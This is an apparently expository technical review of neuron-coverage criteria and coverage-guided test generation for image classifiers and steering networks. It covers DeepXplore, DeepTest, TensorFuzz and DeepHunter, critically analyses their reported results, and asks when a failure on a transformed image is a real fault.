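| Network | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (classifier, small photographs) | 96.5% | 12.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
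| FCNet5 (classifier, handwritten digits) | 96.1% | 61.2% | 15.0% | 4.3% |
| DAVE2 (steering) | 78.1% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Average of eight | 85.6% | 22.8% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Of the eight networks, DenseNet121 has the highest coverage at t = 0 and the lowest at t = 0.5, so the ranking of networks by coverage depends on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues, who study whether higher coverage makes a better test set, plot most of their results at 0.2. This threshold is practical because coverage has hardly any room to rise at t = 0, and the images activate only a small part of the network at the two highest thresholds. But the definition of neuron coverage gives no reason to prefer one threshold to another, and *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through the network, still reports neuron coverage at the same four values.

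A single threshold for the whole network is also a problem because neurons differ widely in the outputs they normally produce, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepGauge*. A neuron whose output is always small and varies little will practically never pass the threshold, whatever the image. Another neuron may have such a high average output that nearly every image activates it. *FakeSpotter* (2019), a detector of computer-generated faces, gives each layer its own threshold, equal to the average output of the layer's neurons on training images. That helps with differences between layers but not between neurons in the same layer.

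### Scaling the activations

Layers also differ in the range of their outputs. One layer may produce values up to 50 and another only up to 1, and a threshold of 0.75 would mean something different in each. Pei and colleagues therefore scale a layer's outputs for each image:

scaled output = (output − lowest output in the layer) / (highest output in the layer − lowest output in the layer)

Unless a layer's outputs are all equal, its most active neuron gets the value 1 and so counts as activated at any threshold below 1. Every image, even one of random noise, therefore covers at least one neuron in each such layer.

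Scaling also hides how strongly an image activates the layer as a whole. The scaled values of the seed in the example could come from raw outputs of 8, 0.8, 2.4 and 0, and those of the foggy copy from 0.4, 2, 0.6 and 0. An output of 2 from neuron 2 would then scale to 1 in the foggy copy, while a higher output of 2.4 from neuron 3 would scale to only 0.3 in the seed. If the tester applied the threshold of 0.25 to the raw outputs, the seed would cover three neurons and the foggy copy would add none. Ma and colleagues object to the scaling because the highest and lowest outputs change from image to image, so a scaled value of 0.3 corresponds to different raw outputs in different images.

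The programmer has to decide how to handle some special cases. In a layer without ReLU, outputs can be negative. Scaling turns outputs of −3, −1 and 2 into 0, 0.4 and 1, so at t = 0 two of the three neurons count as activated, although only one had a positive output. A steering network usually ends in a single neuron, whose output is both the highest and the lowest in its layer, so the scaling formula divides zero by zero.

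### What counts as one neuron?

The programmer can count a feature map in a convolutional layer as one neuron, because a single kernel produced it, or count each position in the map as a separate neuron. For example, a 3 × 3 map might have a value of 0.9 at one position and 0 at the other eight. If each position is a neuron and the threshold t is 0.25, one neuron in nine is active. If the whole map is one neuron, the program must first reduce it to a single number. The neuron is inactive if the program uses the mean, 0.1, and active if it uses the maximum, 0.9.

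The two ways of counting neurons give very different totals. Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons for their main version of the steering network DAVE-2, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues list 82,669, 53 times as many. This changes the coverage figures. At t = 0.75, ten driving images cover 2.5% of this network by the first count, but a hundred cover only 0.7% by the second. The groups used different random images, but that can hardly explain why ten times as many images cover a smaller share.

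The way neurons are counted also determines which part of the network dominates the result. For VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet classifier, Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons. The architecture gives this number if each feature map is counted once: 4,224 maps from the convolutional layers, 1,472 from the pooling layers (which only shrink the maps and have no weights), and 9,192 neurons from the three fully connected layers at the end, where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Those three layers therefore account for over 60% of the count. If every position in a feature map were counted separately, the earlier layers would dominate instead, because the early feature maps have tens of thousands of positions each.

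Testers may also leave layers out. When Pei and colleagues timed their tool reaching 100% coverage, they excluded the fully connected layers of the image networks because some neurons there are very hard to activate. For VGG-16, that would leave 5,696 of the 14,888 neurons. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same threshold, scaling, counting method and choice of layers.

### Finer criteria from DeepGauge

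Neuron coverage measures only whether each neuron activates. Ma and colleagues proposed five criteria that capture more detail about a neuron's behaviour. Three of them use the range of each neuron's outputs on the training images, which the tester finds by running the whole training set through the network once and recording every neuron's lowest and highest output.

Suppose one neuron's outputs on the training data range from 0 to 8. It outputs 7 for the seed, 1 for the foggy copy, 5 for the blurred copy and 9 for an overexposed copy.

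k-multisection neuron coverage divides the training range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the test images reach. With k = 4, the sections are 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8. The foggy copy, the blurred copy and the seed each reach a different one, so the neuron's coverage is 3/4. The overexposed copy lies outside the range and adds nothing here. For the whole network, the program adds up the covered sections of all neurons and divides by k times the number of neurons.

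Neuron boundary coverage is based on outputs outside the range. Every neuron has two outer regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest. The overexposed copy reaches the upper region, so this neuron has a coverage of 1/2. Strong neuron activation coverage includes only the upper region, so here it is 1/1. Over the whole network, neuron boundary coverage is the number of outer regions reached divided by twice the number of neurons, and strong neuron activation coverage is the number of upper regions reached divided by the number of neurons.

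If the neuron in this example uses ReLU, its boundary coverage can't exceed 1/2, because its output can't fall below 0, the lowest training output. Ma and colleagues found that tests reached upper regions more often than lower ones in most of their settings, and they suspect ReLU is the cause.

Ma and colleagues call the outer regions "corner-case regions", but an output in such a region doesn't prove that the image is unusual. Ordinary test images of handwritten digits, which resemble the training images, reached the upper region of 13.5% of the neurons (20 of 148) in a classifier called LeNet-4. When Ma and colleagues raised each upper limit by one standard deviation of the neuron's outputs, only one neuron was left, so the other 19 had exceeded their training maximum by no more than that amount.

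The other two criteria compare the neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. In the four-neuron example with k = 1, neuron 1 is the most active for the seed and the blurred copy, and neuron 2 is the most active for the foggy copy, so coverage is 2/4. This criterion has no threshold, and scaling does not change the ranking. Apart from ties, top-1 coverage equals the neuron coverage computed by scaling each layer for each image, as Pei and colleagues do, with the threshold set just below 1.

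The top-k neuron patterns metric records the k most active neurons in every layer for each input and counts the distinct combinations. The example has one layer and two patterns, {1} and {2}. Because the result is a count rather than a percentage, it doesn't show how much remains to be covered.

### How the finer criteria depend on their settings

Ma and colleagues tested three classifiers of handwritten digits and two ImageNet classifiers. These are some of their results for unaltered test images:

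| Criterion | LeNet-4, 10,000 digits | VGG-19, 5,000 photographs | ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 70.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 58.8% | 26.8% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

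The number of images limits some of these values. An image gives each neuron one output and can therefore cover at most one of its sections. With k = 10,000, a set of 5,000 photographs can't cover more than half the sections, so ResNet-50's 22.8% is nearly half of the possible maximum. Similarly, the number of patterns can't exceed the number of photographs. On the ImageNet classifiers, almost every photograph produced a pattern of its own even with k = 1, so the criterion measured little more than the number of photographs. These networks have 25 and 176 layers, and two images give different patterns if the leading neuron differs in just one layer.

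To support their criteria, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the test images. Neuron coverage stayed almost the same at all four thresholds, while most of the new measures rose. Boundary coverage on ResNet-50, for example, rose from 4.1% to 11.5% with one type of attack. But each enlarged set had twice as many images as the original, and they did not report the effect of adding the same number of ordinary images. This comparison would be essential for k-multisection coverage and the pattern counts, which depend heavily on the number of images. It matters less for the large rise in boundary coverage, because another type of attack added just as many images and raised it only to 4.7%.

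The new criteria still depend on settings that the tester chooses, such as k or the margin around the training range. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) criticises them for dividing continuous outputs into covered and uncovered states, and proposes measuring how a layer's outputs are distributed instead. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), one of the 2021 paper's requirements for a good criterion is that the tester should not have to set any such values by hand.

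### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

None of these criteria accounts for the connections between layers. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted a stricter criterion that does, because a few training images can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, they based it on modified condition/decision coverage, a rule for testing aircraft software. Under this rule, if a program makes a decision based on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

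Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. In their main version, sign-sign coverage, two test images cover a pair of neurons if

- the first neuron switches between active and inactive from one image to the other,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
- the second neuron, in the next layer, switches too.

A neuron is active here if its weighted sum, before ReLU, is zero or more. Coverage is the share of these neuron pairs that the test set covers. In a covered pair, both neurons switch between active and inactive from one image to the other, so each is active for one of the two images. A test set that covers all pairs therefore activates every neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output), but a test set that activates every hidden neuron doesn't necessarily cover all pairs. Three variants replace one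 or both of the switches with a sufficiently large change in the neuron's value.

Their worked example uses a small network with two inputs and no biases. For the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the three neurons in the second layer have these weighted sums:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | First neuron of the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
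| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Only the first neuron of the second layer switches, and the first neuron of the next layer switches with it, so the two inputs cover this pair. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the one switch independently affects the other, but here the switch in the next layer depends on a different neuron. The neuron in the next layer multiplies the second layer's three outputs by 2, −7 and 1. Switching off the first neuron alone lowers the sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as active. The sum falls to −14 only because the second neuron rises from 0 to 2, and 2 × (−7) = −14. The criterion allows the second neuron's value to change as long as it doesn't switch, so a covered pair shows that two neurons switched together but not that one caused the other to switch.

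The criterion also takes a lot of computation. The number of pairs between two fully connected layers is the product of their sizes, so two layers of 4,096 neurons, as in VGG-16, give almost 16.8 million pairs. For smaller networks, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each neuron and got similar coverage. For VGG-16, they grouped neurons and tested 2,000 random pairs of groups.

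## How does coverage guide the search for images on which a network fails?

Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether the network's answers are right, so a search that only raised coverage could end with a large collection of images that the network handles correctly. Testing tools therefore also check the output. DeepXplore checks whether several networks disagree, DeepTest checks whether a steering angle is too far from the right one, and the fuzzing tools that followed in 2018 use various definitions of an error. According to Guo and colleagues, such tools assume that higher coverage makes tests more likely to uncover errors. The founding papers report enough numbers to examine this assumption.

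### DeepXplore: changing pixels along a gradient

DeepXplore starts from a seed image that all the networks under test assign to the same class c. It picks one network at random and tries to change the image so that this network drops c while the others keep it. It also tries to activate a neuron that has been inactive so far. Pei and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity, which the program makes as large as it can:

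objective = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here x is the image and Fⱼ is the network that should change its answer. The sum runs over the other networks, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The last term contains fₙ(x), the output of the inactive neuron. The tester chooses λ₁, the weight on lowering Fⱼ's probability for c, and λ₂, the weight on coverage.

Suppose three classifiers give "stop" the probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 for a clear stop sign, and DeepXplore has picked the third. The inactive neuron outputs 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values used in the main search on images, the objective is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 + 0 = 0.85. In a darker version of the picture, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.40, and the neuron outputs 0.5. The objective rises to 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 1.25, so the darker picture is an improvement, though only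 0.05 of the 0.40 increase comes from coverage.

To find such a change, DeepXplore computes the gradient, which tells it for every pixel how much the objective would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Where training adjusts the weights, DeepXplore adjusts the image:

new image = old image + s · gradient

where s is the step size. It repeats this until the chosen network disagrees with the others. Then it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to the next seed. It picks a new inactive neuron at every step, and it stops when coverage reaches the level that the tester has set.

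Left to itself, this procedure would produce adversarial examples. To get something that a camera might record, DeepXplore modifies the gradient before each step according to one of three rules:

- For lighting, every pixel changes by the same amount. If the mean of the gradient is positive the whole picture gets brighter, and if it is negative the picture gets darker.
- For occlusion, only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, and the program can place the rectangle anywhere.
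- For dirt on the lens, only small square patches change, and they can only get darker.

Apart from a set of example pictures, all the image results in the paper come from the lighting rule, which brightens or darkens the whole picture depending on the sign of the mean gradient. If a picture had four pixels with gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the mean would be 1 and all four would get brighter, including the one with the negative gradient. The networks' thousands of neurons therefore influence only whether the picture gets brighter or darker at each step. A tester could find much the same images without gradients or coverage by trying every brightness level in turn. The rule also allows a completely white picture.

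Disagreements between networks are also easy to find. Pei and colleagues trained almost identical versions of the digit classifier LeNet-1. When the training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, DeepXplore needed 616 steps on average to find the first disagreement. With one extra filter per convolutional layer, it needed about 70. The search failed to find a disagreement within its 1,000-step limit only when the training sets differed by a single image. The generated images lie between the networks' decision boundaries, where each network switches from one answer to another. Two networks that differ at all will usually have such a gap somewhere, so a large number of disagreements is unsurprising.

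### Does coverage help DeepXplore?

Pei and colleagues support the use of neuron coverage with an experiment on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. They compared 100 pairs of images showing the same digit with 100 pairs showing different digits. Images in both groups activated about 84 neurons each. Same-digit pairs shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for different-digit pairs. They conclude that coverage is a good estimate of how many of the network's learned rules a test set exercises.

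The experiment shows that adding a new class to a test set tends to raise coverage, but a tester could detect new classes by counting them. A search for failures has to find images of familiar classes that the network misclassifies. If a classifier mistakes a foggy stop sign for a yield sign, the image may activate only neurons that ordinary yield signs have already activated, in which case coverage doesn't rise.

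A more direct test is to run the search with and without the coverage term. Pei and colleagues did this three times with 2,000 digit images, setting the term's weight, λ₂, first to 0 and then to 1, ten times its value in their main search. They measured coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on | "Diversity", off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
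| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Adding the coverage term to the search raised neuron coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements between networks by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues don't regard the drop as a loss, since many disagreements can share one cause, and they argue that the coverage term makes the images more diverse.

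The last column measures diversity as the average L1 distance between a generated image and its seed, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Two generated images can both be far from their seeds and have the same flaw, so a larger distance doesn't establish the greater variety that would make this a good trade. Because this experiment used the lighting rule, the distance is the amount by which the picture got brighter or darker. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if their values run from 0 to 1, as they probably do judging by the size of the distances, the average change per pixel in the first run rose from 0.30 to 0.36. The experiment therefore suggests that the coverage term pushed the brightness further from the original, but it doesn't establish whether the images exposed more kinds of error.

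Giving coverage more weight did not speed up the search. When Pei and colleagues raised λ₂, the weight on coverage, from 0.5 to 3, the average time to the first disagreement rose from 1.55 to 1.85 seconds on ImageNet, and it also rose on digits and driving images.

Across image and malware networks, DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. But DeepXplore raises coverage so easily that full coverage is a weak reason to stop testing. With fully connected layers excluded, it reached 100% on each of three ImageNet classifiers in under 46 seconds, starting from 35 seed images. The digit classifiers took about 7 seconds and 9 seeds, and the steering networks took about 10 to 12 seconds and 12 seeds. Since ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a tester who stopped at full coverage would have used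 images from at most 35 of them.

### DeepTest: stacking transformations

DeepTest applies ready-made transformations such as blur, rotation and higher contrast, without using gradients, and keeps the images that raise coverage. Tian and colleagues tried it on three steering networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. Epoch is a single convolutional network. Chauffeur has a convolutional part that extracts features from each frame and a recurrent part that combines the features of 100 consecutive frames. Rambo merges three convolutional networks, called S1, S2 and S3 below, and takes as input the differences between three consecutive frames.

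The search is greedy, meaning that it takes any improvement as soon as it finds one and never goes back on it. It keeps the images in a stack, starting with the seeds, and works as follows:

1. Take the top image from the stack.
2. Choose two transformations and a random strength for each. The first comes from a list of transformations that have already raised coverage for this image, or is random if the list is empty. The second is always random.
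3. Apply both and compute the coverage.
4. If coverage has risen, save the new image as a test, put it on the stack and add both transformations to the list. If not, count a failed attempt.
5. Go back to step 2 until the number of failed attempts reaches a limit, then start again with the next image.

Since every saved image goes back on the stack, the changes add up. An image saved in the third generation has been transformed six times, and the algorithm sets no limit on the total. Two 20-degree rotations tilt the road by 40 degrees, more than the 30 degrees that Tian and colleagues allow for a single rotation.

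They compared the coverage of 100 seed images with that of two larger sets made from the same seeds: 7,000 images with a single transformation each, and only the images that the guided search saved. They counted a neuron as active above a threshold of 0.2.

| Network | 100 seeds | 7,000 images, one transformation each | Guided search | Images saved by the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 254 |
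| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 221 |
| Rambo S1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 864 for all of Rambo |
| Rambo S2 | 30% | 58% | 70% | |
| Rambo S3 | 97% | 97% | 98% | |

The 254 guided images cover more of Chauffeur than the 7,000 others do, but they are only the images that the search kept. Every rejected image also had to be run through the network, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the guided images combine at least two transformations while the others have one. Random pairs of transformations might have raised coverage just as much.

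A search guided by coverage also favours some transformations over others. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, rotation raised the median coverage of a single image by 134%, shear by 113%, translation by 99% and blur by only 28%. In Epoch, shear raised it by 398% and blur by 21%. In these two networks, the search therefore favours geometric changes, which a car's camera rarely records and for which the correct steering angle is least certain. In Chauffeur's recurrent part, nearly the same neurons were active whichever transformation was applied, so coverage offers almost no guidance there.

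Tian and colleagues argue that coverage is still a sensible guide because it changes with what the network does. For each image they compared the share of active neurons with the predicted steering angle, with left as positive and right as negative. The rank correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three are statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank. The correlation for Epoch is strong, with more neurons tending to be active the further left the network steers. This pattern has no evident connection with errors, since a correct left turn would activate as many neurons as a mistaken one.

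### How DeepTest counts errors

For the steering networks, Tian and colleagues count an output as an error if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² > λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the angle that the human driver chose for the seed and θₜ is the network's angle for the transformed image. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, the average of the squared differences from the human angles. The factor λ sets the tolerance. They present this as a metamorphic relation, but it needs the driver's angle for every seed, so it doesn't work on unlabelled pictures.

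The paper puts angles on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If the errors are on the same scale, Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06 and a λ of 5 allow a squared difference of 0.3, or a difference of 0.55 (almost 14 degrees). Epoch has an MSE of 0.10 and may deviate by almost 18 degrees. The least accurate network thus gets the largest tolerance, so the error counts don't compare the networks fairly. At λ = 1, even an unaltered image breaks the rule if the network's error on it is above average.

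For simple transformations such as blur or rotation, a filter also discards any setting at which the network's MSE differs from its MSE on the original images by more than a small amount ε. This should remove cases like large rotations, where the correct steering angle has probably changed. But it also removes transformations that leave the correct angle unchanged and make the network fail most of the time.

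With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

One sentence of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree on the figures given here. Fog accounts for 70% of all errors, and Rambo in fog alone for 65%. The paper reports more than 6,000 errors, but most of them show the same thing, that one network fails on one kind of artificial fog. The cause may be Rambo's unusual input, which is based on differences between frames. Fog lowers contrast and so shrinks these differences, and if the fog's pattern changes from frame to frame, it adds differences unrelated to the road. Tian and colleagues don't investigate this.

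They didn't apply the filter to fog, rain or guided images, reasoning that fog and rain should leave the steering angle unchanged and that a guided image combines several transformations. In a separate retraining experiment, Epoch's MSE before retraining was 0.18 on foggy images and 0.10 on the originals. The difference of 0.08 is well above the filter's 0.03 limit, so the filter would have removed Epoch's fog errors if it had been applied to them.

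The total also depends heavily on λ. With the same ε, it falls from 39,690 at λ = 1 to 3,464 at λ = 10, and the count from the simple transformations alone falls from 23,391 to 3. No value of λ is a natural choice, so the total cannot establish how many errors the networks really have.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, in which the network's angle was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. False alarms made up a larger share of the reported errors for the simple transformations (27 of 330) than for fog (34 of 4,448).

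These results don't isolate the contribution of coverage, because they include no comparison with a search that stacks random transformations to the same depth but ignores coverage. If the 820 errors in the last row come from the 1,339 images that the guided search saved, 61% of those images caused an error. That is a high rate, but the rain and fog images caused thousands of errors without any search.

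### Coverage-guided fuzzing

DeepXplore needs the gradients of several networks, and DeepTest works through its images in a fixed order. Coverage-guided fuzzing is simpler and more general, and programmers had used it for years to find crashes in ordinary software. A fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, called the corpus. It repeatedly picks an input from the corpus, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input crashes the program, the fuzzer reports it. If it runs code that no earlier input ran, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus as a basis for further changes.

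The corpus lets the fuzzer reach a rare state in several small steps. Suppose a fault occurs only after three conditions hold, and a random change satisfies each one about once in a thousand attempts. Satisfying all three with one change would take about a billion attempts. A fuzzer that counts each condition as new coverage can keep the input and continue from there, so it needs about three thousand attempts. The advantage disappears if the coverage measure doesn't register the intermediate steps. The designer of a fuzzer for neural networks has to decide what counts as new coverage, how far an image may change and what counts as an error.

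### TensorFuzz

In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) applied the method to neural networks, for the first time as far as they knew. Like Sun and colleagues, they considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, since 25 random images can activate almost every neuron of a digit classifier. TensorFuzz instead treats an image's activations as the coordinates of a point. It finds the nearest stored point and adds the image to the corpus if the distance between the two exceeds a limit L.

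For example, suppose TensorFuzz tracks two neurons, has stored the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and uses a distance threshold of L = 0.5. An image with activations (0.9, 0.2) lies 0.22 from the first point, so TensorFuzz doesn't keep it. An image with activations (0.5, 0.6) lies 0.64 from the nearest point, so TensorFuzz adds it to the corpus. A fuzzer that used neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.4 would reject this second image, because earlier images have already activated each neuron, though never both at once.

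Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the last layer or the one before it, but the tester has to choose L and the layers by trial and error. If L is too small, almost every image counts as new, and if it is too large, the corpus stops growing.

TensorFuzz changes images by adding random noise to the pixels. It does not apply fog, rain or blur. The tester can cap the L∞ distance between a changed image and its original seed, meaning the largest change to any single pixel. The cap applies to the whole chain of changes, so many small steps can't add up to a change larger than the cap.

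TensorFuzz's two experiments on images look for numerical faults rather than misclassified images. In one, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless formula for the loss. The formula yields NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result, on rare inputs. No image in the dataset produced a NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all ten runs, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. Odena and Goodfellow point out that a gradient would be hard to use here, because no output is "almost" NaN.

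The other experiment compared a classifier that stored its numbers with 32 bits to a copy that used 16, a common way to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the seeds it tried, and a random search with the same number of changes found none.

This is better evidence for guidance than DeepXplore or DeepTest offers, because there is a control. It is less clear that the coverage rule explains the result. Odena and Goodfellow don't describe the random search in enough detail to tell if it could build on its own altered images. If it always restarted from the seeds, part of TensorFuzz's advantage comes from making further changes to already altered images, which a fuzzer that kept images at random would also do. In *TensorFuzz*, a later version of the paper, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019)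 applied the tool to further practical problems, including faulty loss functions in popular code on GitHub.

### DeepHunter

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuzzer built specifically to find misclassified images. *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for FeedForward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented the same tool at a software engineering conference. DeepHunter uses the same four affine transformations as DeepTest, plus four that change pixel values (brightness, contrast, blur and noise). The seeds are images that the classifier gets right, and a changed label counts as an error.

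Where DeepTest lets changes pile up freely, DeepHunter limits them in two ways. An image may go through only one affine transformation in its whole history, because several in a row are likely to make it meaningless. It may go through any number of pixel changes as long as the result passes this test:

- if fewer than a share a of the pixels have changed, each may have changed by any amount,
- otherwise, no pixel may have changed by as much as b × 255.

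The tester sets a and b between 0 and 1. If the image has had an affine transformation, the program compares it with the version from just after that transformation, so that the pixels line up.

In a picture of 100 × 100 pixels with a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, up to 199 pixels may change completely. If more change, each must stay within 50 of its original value. This rule would allow a change that erases a distant sign of 14 × 14 pixels, which affects only 196 pixels. It would also rule out realistic fog, which in the scattering model's example changed the red paint of a sign at 50 m by 101 but left the word on the sign readable. Limits on pixel changes are therefore a poor test of whether a person can still recognise the object.

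DeepHunter processes images in batches, since a graphics card can handle many at once. It makes more attempts to change images that have changed little so far, because they have more room to change. After each round it discards unchanged images. It also sets aside those that caused an error and never returns them to the pool, so the search doesn't produce endless variations on one failure. It adds the remaining images to the pool as a new batch if together they raise coverage. To keep tiny differences in a neuron's output from counting as new, it divides the outputs into ranges and counts only values in a range not yet reached.

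Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven image classifiers with each of six coverage criteria. The criteria were neuron coverage, four of its refinements from DeepGauge, and bottom-k coverage, which is the share of neurons that have been among the k least active in their layer.

| Criterion that guided the search | Average coverage, seeds → after fuzzing | Images that caused an error, all seven classifiers |
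|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% → 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% → 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.4% → 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% → 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% → 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% → 32.2% | 54,200 |

The search guided by neuron coverage found the fewest errors. Larger rises in coverage did not reliably come with more errors. The search guided by k-multisection coverage raised coverage by 47 percentage points but found fewer errors than the search guided by bottom-k coverage, which raised it by 4.

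The search guided by neuron coverage found no errors on the classifier ResNet-20. After 24 batches, no new image raised coverage, so the pool stopped growing. DeepHunter could then only apply one more change to images it already had, and under its cautious limits one change rarely caused an error. Images can move further from their seeds when a criterion's coverage is easier to raise. The differences in the last column may therefore reflect how much change each criterion permitted more than how well it guided the search towards faults. The ranking is different on the smallest networks, and neuron coverage found the most errors of all six criteria on LeNet-4. Xie and colleagues set out to answer four questions, none of which involves comparing these searches with one that keeps images regardless of coverage.

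Xie and colleagues also used the generated images to compare versions of a network from different stages of training. All versions had classified the seeds correctly. On images from the search guided by neuron boundary coverage, the early versions scored 86.4% on average and the intermediate ones 91.5%. The gap was much smaller on images from the search guided by neuron coverage, where the scores were 94.2% and 95.7%. The fully trained versions would score 100% because the researchers kept only images that these versions classified correctly. The test can therefore rank the two earlier stages, but it can't measure how much better the final version is.

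### Fuzzers since then

Later tools mostly keep the loop and replace one of its parts. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists several such tools. DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for the sequence of changes that raises coverage most. This method tries many sequences and makes more attempts with the promising ones. Other tools use genetic algorithms, which treat images or transformations as a population, keep the best by coverage and recombine them. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues describe a typical fuzzing run as ending when coverage reaches a preset level or the computing budget runs out. They add that testers increasingly use coverage to choose a small set of seeds from a large collection, then fuzz only those.

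Zhang and Sui (2026) aim to speed up fuzzing in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*. Their fuzzer takes a specification for each image, which gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound and requires the label to stay the same within those bounds. It scales the size of each pixel's change to the width of that pixel's bounds. It adds an image to the corpus if the image activates a new neuron or violates the specification, so unlike DeepHunter, it continues to change images that have already caused an error. The direction of a change can be random or follow the gradient that most increases the network's loss, as in an adversarial attack.

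The experiments covered six networks, trained on traffic signs and two collections of small photographs, and more than 400 specifications. In the same time, the new fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs as a conventional fuzzer and found up to four times as many violations. Much of the gain comes from better use of the hardware, because the conventional fuzzer handles one image at a time and the new one handles many specifications together. Most of the extra images probably added little, since the number of violations grew much less than the number of inputs.

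Bounds on single pixels suit noise better than weather, because fog changes neighbouring pixels together. If the bounds were wide enough for fog and each pixel could vary independently, the sign would be unrecognisable in many of the permitted images, and a changed label on one of those would not be a fault.

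## When is a failure on a transformed image a real fault?

Coverage-guided tools report hundreds of errors, all on the assumption that the transformation left the correct answer unchanged. Guo and colleagues define an error as a deviation between a network's output and the expected result. For a generated image, the expected result is just the label of the seed image it was made from. If the transformation changed the correct answer, the tool can report a correct output as an error and miss a wrong one.

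Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. A tool that keeps the label 6 then reports a fault if the classifier outputs the correct answer, 9, and reports nothing if it outputs 6. Rotating the 6 by only 10 degrees, or an 8 by 180 degrees, leaves the label correct, so the risk of a wrong label depends on both the strength of the transformation and the class. Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees probably changes the correct steering angle too, but nobody can say by how much. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, no person could read a stop sign 100 m away.

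A reported failure can therefore mean four different things:

| What happened | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid image, real error | people see a stop sign in light fog, the classifier answers "yield" | as a fault |
| Valid image, changed label | a 6 rotated into a 9 | as a fault only if the answer is wrong for the new label |
| Image no longer belongs to the task | fog hides the sign completely | not at all |
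| Valid image that will hardly ever occur | a sign caked in snow in a tropical city | as a fault of low priority |

The network's output is not enough to tell these cases apart, because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an image. An animal classifier, for example, names an animal even when it is given a picture of a car.

### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The image doesn't have to look realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may still be recognisable as a dog.

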